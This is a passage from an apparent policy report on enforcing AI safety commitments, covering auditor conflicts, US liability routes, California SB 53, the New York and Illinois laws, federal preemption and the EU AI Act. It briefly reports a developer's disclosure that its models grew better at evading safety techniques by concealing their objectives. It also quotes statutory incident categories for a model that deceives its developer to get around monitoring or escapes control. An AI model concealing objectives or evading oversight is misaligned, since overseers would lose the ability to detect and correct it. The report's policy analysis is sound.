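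The audited company usually pays, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. Financial auditing has the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many such services to the public companies they audit and created a board to inspect audit firms. The accord has no similar safeguards, so a firm could help design a developer's controls and then certify that they work, a conflict that Desai singles out.

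Accreditation provides a check on the auditors themselves. For ISO/IEC 42001, national accreditation bodies assess the firms that issue certificates. There is no equally established system for testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and the necessary skills are rarely found together. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might misuse them, while professional auditors know how to assess controls and evidence. Neither skill alone qualifies someone to judge every aspect of an AI system. One new American scheme combines a conventional audit of security controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

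Desai has a commercial interest in this argument. The article discloses that she is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits. Stricter accreditation rules would bring business to firms like hers and keep some competitors out. But anyone can confirm her main criticism, that the accord doesn't define a qualified auditor, by reading the one-page document.

An auditor's strongest sanction is to refuse a favourable opinion. This is a serious threat to a listed company because securities regulators require audited accounts and lenders rely on them. Under the accord, an unfavourable opinion goes to a committee of the developer's board, and the developer can still release the model. The audit would be much more binding if a law, an insurer or a large customer required a favourable opinion before release.

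### The six answers

1. Whom does it bind, and by what act? A standard binds a developer only if a law, a contract or the company itself adopts it. The June order instructs federal agencies, while developers choose whether to take part.
2. How exact is the duty? Test procedures can be very exact. The level of acceptable risk is often left to the developer or, for the NSA's cyber threshold, kept secret.
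3. Who can see a breach? Testers and auditors can, within the access they have negotiated. The public depends on what they are allowed to publish.
4. Who can act, and with what? Testers can publish, and auditors can refuse a favourable opinion. Only the developer, or an authority with separate powers, can stop a release.
5. How fast? Testers can produce results in days if they get access, and the government's review lasts up to 30. Writing a standard takes years.
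6. Who can change or review the rule? Standards bodies revise their texts slowly and by consensus. A president can revoke the June order at any time, officials can move the secret threshold without telling the public, and the order itself provides no appeal.

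## How a voluntary promise can be enforced in court

A court can sometimes punish a developer for skipping a safety test it promised to run, but an auditor who discovers the omission can't. In American law, a voluntary promise can create liability under consumer-protection, securities, negligence, contract or charity law. Each of these laws protects different people, so the outcome depends on who relied on the promise and what they lost.

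Suppose a developer writes on its website, "We test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons before we release it." It then skips the test to release a model a month early. Two months later it sells shares to the public for the first time, with the same sentence in its prospectus. A month after that, an employee reveals that the developer skipped the test, though the model has not hurt anyone so far.

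No court appears to have decided a case like this one, and no company appears to have settled one. The nearest precedents concern claims about what AI products can do. In 2024 the company Evolv settled Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had exaggerated how well its AI scanners detected weapons, and some schools gained the right to cancel their contracts. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 to settle similar charges. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) cites DoNotPay as evidence that regulators already apply old consumer law to AI. That law probably covers statements about AI safety too, but a broken promise about internal tests is harder to prove than an exaggerated claim about a product.

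### Consumer-protection law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Private citizens can't sue under Section 5, but states have similar laws that let their attorneys general, and often consumers, sue.

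The FTC has enforced voluntary promises this way for years, especially about privacy. Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises and accepted an FTC order in 2012. When the FTC later concluded that Facebook had violated the order, the company paid $5 billion. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but each violation of an order can bring a fine of more than $50,000. An order about safety testing would therefore make a company's voluntary promise legally binding, and the company could be fined for breaking it.

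State law can impose large penalties for a company's first violation. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 in civil penalties per violation. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money or property themselves, and can get only refunds and court orders.

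The main obstacle is vague wording. "We take safety seriously" is too general to mislead anyone, but the sentence in the example is specific enough to be true or false. The developer could still argue that people who use its model for spreadsheets never read the sentence or cared about it. The FTC presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety matter to consumers, but a company can try to rebut that presumption.

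The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating the risks that frontier developers' technology poses to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). It asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, and for marketing materials, which would let it compare what the companies told customers with what they did. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, expects voluntary safety statements to become evidence in such cases.

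On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. This suit is closer to the example than the cases against Evolv and DoNotPay because it concerns a frontier developer's own safety claims.

Another suit under California's Unfair Competition Law seeks much more. On November 12, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits call five practices unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and of systems that improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They are not trying to enforce a promise,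 but their evidence includes the companies' own warnings. They will have to persuade a judge to halt new model development across much of the industry. No defendant had responded by November 13.

### Securities law

A company that sells shares to the public must file a prospectus. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought those shares can sue if the prospectus contained a false or misleading statement that a reasonable investor would consider important. They don't have to prove that the company lied on purpose. They can recover roughly the amount the share price fell below the offering price, minus any part the company shows had another cause. For statements made after the offering, investors usually have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also sue.

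Timing is often the main obstacle. In the example, "We test every model" was already false when the developer put it in the prospectus. If the developer had skipped the test a year after the offering, the prospectus would have been true when investors relied on it, and they would need a later false statement, such as one in an annual report. General language is another obstacle. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, refers to the company's "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility", which is probably too broad for an investor to prove false.

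The warnings in the prospectus are more specific. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that they fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure their alignment as a result.

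These warnings partly protect Anthropic, because an investor who bought shares after reading about a danger can't easily argue that the company hid it. But a company can't safely describe something as a mere possibility after it has happened. A federal appeals court let investors pursue such claims against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023. A developer could face the same claim if it warned that it "may" fail to test a model when it had already failed to test one.

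### Negligence

A person whom a model helps to injure can sue its developer for negligence. The person must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. The remedy is compensation. Wildeford summarises three situations in which legal scholars think developers might be liable:

- careless development, for example of a model that creates a destructive computer worm;
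- a model that pursues its goals in harmful ways;
- a failure to take reasonable precautions against malicious users.

Courts often judge reasonable care by what similar companies do, so a developer that skips a common safety test can look careless even if it never promised to run it. The practice doesn't have to be universal. In a 1932 case, a tugboat company was liable for lost barges partly because its tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although radios were not yet standard equipment. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

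A company's own rules are weaker evidence, because the company may have promised more than reasonable care requires. In 1898 Minnesota's highest court refused to let an injured plaintiff use a streetcar company's rulebook to prove negligence, reasoning that this would penalise companies for writing careful rules. Many other courts admit such rules as evidence but don't treat them as the legal standard.

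Causation is usually harder to prove. After an attack, the victims would have to show that the skipped test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would then have fixed it, and that the attacker needed the model's help. Even if they won, they might not receive full compensation. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Once the damage exceeds what a developer and its insurers can pay, any further damage costs the developer nothing.

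### Contract

A promise becomes a contract when it is definite and the other side gives something in return, such as payment. The parties can sue, and so can outsiders the contract was meant to benefit. Courts usually award money for the loss and only sometimes order a company to do what it promised.

A safety policy on a website is usually not a contract with anyone. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "a voluntary framework", which makes it even harder to argue that the policy is a contract. A customer could argue that it reasonably relied on the policy and lost money as a result, but developers' standard terms commonly exclude such promises and cap damages. A bank or hospital that cares about a safety test therefore needs to write the test into its own contract with the developer, with a right to cancel or get a refund.

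### Charity law and OpenAI's undertakings

OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit in 2015 and later proposed ending the nonprofit's control of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In October 2025, both attorneys general allowed the restructuring in return for commitments from OpenAI. The main terms below come from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

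| Subject | What OpenAI undertook |
| --- | --- |
| Control | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, as long as it keeps a special class of shares |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and not shareholders' profits |
| Power to stop a release | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow |
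| Independence | The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but not be a director of the company. Within a year, at least one other director must also serve only the nonprofit |
| Resources | The company must give the nonprofit the staff, research and models it reasonably needs |
| Reporting | The company publishes a yearly report on its progress toward the mission, and its senior staff are available to meet California's attorney general every quarter |
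| Notice | California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or mission, a loss of its right to appoint directors, or a move out of the state |
| Disputes | A San Francisco court decides disputes under the California agreement, which ends only if both sides consent in writing |

An attorney general can ask a court to hold a charity's directors to its purpose, to remove them, or to recover misused assets. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". Members of the public generally can't bring such a case, so enforcement depends on elected officials with many other priorities.

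The undertakings control how OpenAI makes safety decisions, but they don't require any particular test or set fines. OpenAI would break the rule about the mission if it skipped a test to increase profits, but a breach would be much harder to prove if its directors sincerely believed that humanity would be safer with OpenAI ahead of a careless rival.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, committee chair Zico Kolter testified in the 2026 trial of *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. But the committee already had authority over safety before the attorneys general intervened, so their intervention may not explain these requests. Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the committee's part-time members had dedicated staff. In September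 2026, OpenAI had not yet named the second director who would serve only the nonprofit, with about a month left to do so.

This route doesn't apply to Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation that no charity controls. Its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its public purpose, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors do this.

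### What the untested model could cost

In the earlier example, the developer skipped a test and gained $200 million by releasing its model a month early. That figure and those below are invented, except for California's $2,500 penalty.

| Route | Does the claim survive? | Possible cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer protection | Probably, if the sentence mattered to customers | A federal order, plus up to $250 million if California counted 100,000 subscribers as separate violations |
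| Securities | Probably, because the sentence in the prospectus was already false | Up to $500 million, if the news cut the price of 100 million shares from $50 to $45 |
| Negligence | No, because nobody is hurt | Nothing now, but perhaps $1 billion after an attack that did that much harm |
| Contract | Only for a customer that negotiated the promise | A $10 million refund to one large customer |
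| Charity | Only if a charity controls the developer and its directors put profit first | No set fine, but a one-month halt would cost $200 million in profit |

These amounts assume that somebody finds out and wins. Under the same assumptions as before (a 50 percent chance of detection, a 40 percent chance of action and a two-year delay), the expected cost is about $41 million for California's maximum penalty and about $83 million for the shareholders' claim. The $124 million total is still less than the developer gained. The largest claim also belongs to investors, who would recover money because the share price fell, whether or not the model was dangerous.

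### The incentive to promise less

A lawyer can easily protect a developer from these claims by replacing "we will test every model" with "we may test models where appropriate". The public then loses a clear promise, and the developer may become less careful.

OpenAI's two safety frameworks may show this effect. OpenAI can face penalties under California's SB 53 for breaking the document it wrote for legal compliance, which Not For Private Gain calls a "watered-down version" of the voluntary Preparedness Framework. The compliance document omits the voluntary framework's commitment to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of capability, and it applies largely to models released outside the company. The voluntary framework provides for work with outside evaluators, while the compliance document says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". Fear of liability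 is a plausible reason for these differences, but the compliance document might be narrower simply because the statute requires less.

A company's disclosures about risk can also be used against it. Anthropic told investors that regulators had used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny than less transparent rivals face, according to a passage quoted in Lansing's *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought by the nonprofits suing the industry, cites a warning about insurance from an Anthropic filing that was two days old.

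Liability doesn't explain every weakened promise, however. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause.

The usual reply is that disclosure duties limit how vague a company can be. A company selling shares can't just leave out its most serious risks, because investors can sue over misleading omissions as well as false statements. Before Anthropic's prospectus appeared, the publication The State of AI pointed out that being frank about risks and understating them both had drawbacks. Statutes can also require a developer to publish a safety framework.

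This reply is only partly convincing. Disclosure law can require a developer to admit that its model may be dangerous, but not to promise to test it, and even the admission can be brief. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded after a close reading that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. OpenAI's promises are more precise because two attorneys general could have opposed a deal that the company wanted.

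### The six answers

1. Whom does it bind, and by what act? A developer that makes a statement to customers or investors, signs a contract or puts a charity in control. Negligence law can apply even without a promise.
2. How exact is the duty? Usually as exact as the developer's own words. In a negligence case, a judge or jury decides what reasonable care required.
3. Who can see a breach? Employees at first. Once an investigation or lawsuit is under way, lawyers can often demand internal documents that no outsider could otherwise read.
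4. Who can act, and with what? Regulators and attorneys general can seek orders and, under some laws, penalties. Investors, customers and injured people can seek money if they meet the conditions for a claim.
5. How fast? Often years. A judge can issue an emergency order within days, but rarely does so before the facts are clear.
6. Who can change or review the rule? A developer can reword a promise for the future but can't erase what it has already told people. Higher courts can review a judgment, and OpenAI needs California's consent to end its agreement with the state.

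## State laws in the United States and the federal effort to override them

A court can hold a developer to a safety promise only if the developer made one. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, makes such promises partly mandatory by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that begin to apply in 2027. The Trump administration wants Congress to bar states from regulating AI development.

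### Whom SB 53 covers

The statute, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), puts duties on two groups. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company can exceed the threshold by improving a model it already has. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year.

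Suppose a startup trains a frontier model but has only $100 million in annual revenue. Under SB 53, it must publish a short report when it releases the model, tell the state about serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, so the startup can't be fined under SB 53 for ignoring these duties.

The Act covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share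 price doesn't count as property damage.

### How a company's own rule becomes law

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, such as setting capability thresholds, using outside assessors, protecting model weights and managing the risks of models used only inside the company. The Act doesn't set the thresholds or specify how good a safeguard must be. The company decides both, and the state can penalise it for failing to follow its own framework.

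The developer in the earlier example skipped a biological-weapons test it had promised to run. If that promise is in its SB 53 framework, skipping the test is itself a violation, even if nobody relied on the promise and the model turns out to be harmless.

The developer can still change the rule. It must review its framework at least once a year, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and justify it. The Act doesn't require anyone to approve the change or find the justification convincing. A company could apparently loosen a rule, release a model the next day and tell the public three weeks later. Anthropic's voluntary promise to publish a new version by the day it takes effect is stricter.

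*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, defends the general approach. Because companies have much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions, but it requires them to disclose evidence and gives public bodies a way to check it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

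This is a good argument against writing detailed tests into a statute, but a weaker one for letting companies choose how much safety to promise. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. The law therefore helps most when a company has made a precise promise and is tempted to abandon it, and least when the company has made none.

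### What the state and the public can see

When a large frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. An omission like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro could now bring a penalty if the model was above the computing threshold.

The public sees much less about models that a company uses only internally. A large frontier developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists and rival researchers can't point out a bad assessment.

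A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
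- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer therefore would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, as long as nobody was hurt. The intrusion into Hugging Face appears to fall outside the definition for a similar reason. Only the last item can apply before any harm occurs, and it requires the developer to judge whether the risk has materially increased.

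Employees may notice risks that developers' reports leave out. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a violation of the Act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

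These protections have more legal force than most of the Act. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and a court can award legal fees and order temporary relief that stays in effect during an appeal. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An engineer outside the safety teams has to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

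### A small fine and no power to stop a release

A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a missing report, a misleading statement or a failure to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so no rival company or member of the public can bring the case if the attorney general declines to. The Act gives nobody the power to block or withdraw a model.

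The developer in the earlier example gained $200 million by skipping a test, and its expected cost for one violation was about $170,000. The attorney general would have to count more than 1,200 separate violations before the breach became unprofitable. The Act doesn't define how to count violations, but one skipped test is unlikely to produce that many.

A violation may have other consequences, though. A public lawsuit could worry customers and investors, and a court's finding that a developer ignored its own safety rules would help people suing it under other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place.

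### What the legislature removed

SB 53 is the result of two rounds of scaling back. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, first proposed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut their models down. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop dangerous conduct. The penalty for a violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations.

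Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill targeted the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

The new bill also became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September 2025 hearing, *SB 53* (2025), lists changes made to address opponents' concerns.

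| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | After the amendments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Outside audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue of a large developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
| Risk assessments of internal models | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Certain types of critical incident | Included events that caused no harm | Only events that cause harm |
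| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Definition of who is covered | The attorney general could adjust it by regulation | A state department can only recommend changes to the legislature |

The loss of the audits probably mattered more than the tenfold cut in the penalty. Without audits, the attorney general has to learn about a violation from the company's own documents, an employee or an outside critic. Even with a $10 million penalty, the expected cost of the skipped test would have been under $2 million, against a gain of $200 million.

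Anthropic supported the bill, while several industry associations opposed it or wanted further changes. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0. The cuts may have been necessary to get any law enacted after the veto, and even a modest law can do more than a vetoed bill.

### The Midas Project's two allegations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model at that level, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

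OpenAI denied breaking the law. It acknowledged that its framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

The dispute depends on whether the framework's rule applied to any model with High cyber capability or only to those that also had long-range autonomy. On the first reading, OpenAI broke its rule on the day it released the model. On the second, it broke the rule only if the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI itself had measured whether it did. The safeguards and the danger to the public would be the same on either reading.

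It isn't clear how a judge would settle this. In contract cases, courts often read an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI. But they are usually reluctant to penalise someone under a rule that didn't clearly forbid the conduct. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so an honest misreading could still be a violation. The penalty would depend on its severity.

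The Midas Project made its second allegation in September, over OpenAI's releases of Astra. OpenAI denied this one too. OpenAI's commitment to stop further development at the Critical level, which Astra had reached, is in its voluntary framework but not in its compliance document. The attorney general may therefore be unable to enforce that commitment under SB 53, however clearly OpenAI worded it.

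Neither allegation appears to have led to a penalty or a public enforcement case. That doesn't clear OpenAI, because an investigation could be confidential, but it does show how little an outside group can do under this law. The Midas Project can compare a company's documents with its conduct and publish the result, but it can't demand the test records or sue for the penalty.

### New York and Illinois

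New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). The amendments replaced the original text with one very close to SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law sets lower fines than the original proposal and includes no audit requirements or whistleblower protections.

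Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. The comparison below uses the three statutes, including New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing threshold | Above 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue of a large developer | Above $500 million | Same | Same |
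| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue for these penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
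| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |

New York's deadline is one-fifth as long as California's, and it can also start running earlier. California counts from the discovery of an incident, while New York and Illinois count from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Developers in those two states therefore can't wait to finish an internal investigation before reporting. But all three states use the same narrow definition of an incident, so the shorter deadline will rarely apply.

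New York has also given the job to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can write regulations and may consider further reporting requirements, so New York can ask for more information without passing another law. Large developers pay for the office. They must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and can face a penalty of $1,000 a day if they don't. This requirement is only a little like a licence, because the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the Act doesn't make filing conditional on the model being safe.

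Illinois has restored the audits that California and New York removed. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, give it access to unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. These rules are much more specific than the White House accord's call for an external auditor. But they don't expressly stop a firm from both auditing a developer and selling it advice, a combination that was one of the problems at Enron.

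The audit checks whether a company has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says the audits confirm compliance with companies' "own standards", so a developer with low standards could pass. But an Illinois auditor reviewing a case like GPT-5.3-Codex would have to describe any material deviation from the framework and the reason for it. The public would then have an independent reading of the disputed clause, and the attorney general would have a better basis for a lawsuit.

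The three state laws may work as a national standard. Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois legislators estimate the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that developers will offer the same models in these states as everywhere else. OpenAI has endorsed this approach as "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

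The penalties can also add up, because the same failure could violate all three laws. Once all the duties apply in 2028, one violation in each state could cost a developer a total of $3 million the first time and $7 million each time after that. Both amounts are small for a company with billions in revenue.

### The federal effort at preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself. The president can use one to instruct federal agencies, but they need authority from Congress, or a victory in court, to set a state law aside.

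President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. According to the UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, he argued in the order that excessive state regulation would thwart innovation and create a patchwork of 50 regimes that would be especially hard on startups. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a litigation task force to challenge state laws. It also directed officials to identify burdensome laws and consider withholding some federal broadband money from states that had them.

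New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the act, but the department does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws.

A lawsuit against a state AI law could argue that the state is interfering with interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs that affected farmers across the country. New York has also limited its law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which should help its defence. A free-speech claim may be a greater threat to these laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report on how they handled hate speech and misinformation. An AI developer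 could similarly object to having to describe its views on catastrophic risk, though a state could reply that product safety is a more factual subject than hate speech or misinformation.

In a proposal to Congress on March 20, 2026, the White House said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security (reproduced in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). Under the proposal, states could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. California's attorney general could still sue over a deceptive safety claim, but the state probably couldn't require a developer to publish a safety framework. The White House also opposed creating any new federal body to write AI rules.

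Congress has failed twice to pass preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to a defence bill later that year also failed. The most relevant current proposal is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would create a federal framework and block state and local laws on model development for three years.

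| Federal step | Effect on state laws so far | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | In force, with no known suit against the three frontier laws |
| White House legislative framework, March 2026 | None | A recommendation that Congress has not enacted |
| Great American AI Act | None | A discussion draft that nobody has formally introduced |

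ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) counted more than 1,500 AI bills under consideration in state legislatures this year.

The worry about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable given the number of bills, but it applies poorly to frontier safety. The three frontier laws have almost identical definitions, and California and New York let their agencies accept a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as their own. Illinois directs its agency to accept such a standard, but only if it also requires comparable audits. In California, the federal standard could be a voluntary guidance document, but a developer that chose to report under it would break state law if it then failed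 to follow it.

The case for federal control is stronger in national security, because a state emergency office can't read classified intelligence and 50 states can't negotiate with China. But this is a reason to replace the state duties with federal ones. If Congress only removed the state duties, developers would be left with the voluntary accord, the voluntary testing framework and any general law that applied. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, so California has in effect already agreed to yield to a valid federal statute.

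### The six answers

1. Whom does it bind, and by what act? Developers that train a model above 10^26 operations, by statute and without their consent. The main penalties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue.
2. How exact is the duty? Exact about documents and deadlines. The safety standard is as exact as the developer's own framework.
3. Who can see a breach? The public can notice a missing report. Employees see more, state officials receive confidential summaries, and from 2028 an auditor will check compliance in Illinois.
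4. Who can act, and with what? An attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. The three laws give nobody the power to stop a release because a model is dangerous.
5. How fast? Developers must report incidents within 24 hours, 72 hours or 15 days. The laws set no deadline for the state to respond, and a lawsuit could take years.
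6. Who can change or review the rule? A developer can rewrite its framework and publish the change within 30 days. State legislatures can amend the laws, courts can review penalties or strike the laws down, and Congress can override them.

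## Law in the European Union, China and South Korea

European and Chinese officials can take a dangerous model off the market, a power that none of the three American state laws gives. The European Union's AI Act covers large-scale risks from the most capable models, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces those rules mostly after release. China's regulators examine a chatbot before the public can use it, but they look mainly at the content of its answers. South Korea's duties for frontier models resemble Europe's, but its fines are so small that a large developer would barely notice them.

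### What the AI Act requires

Any company that places a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, on the EU market has duties under the EU's AI Act, even if it isn't European and hasn't agreed to them. Since August 2, 2025, these companies have had to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

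Models with "systemic risk" carry heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add smaller models that it considers equally capable. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building one. The main safety duties are in RGPD's *Article 55*, a reprint of that part of the Act, and Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* summarises them. The developer must:

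- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attacks meant to expose dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against cyberattack.

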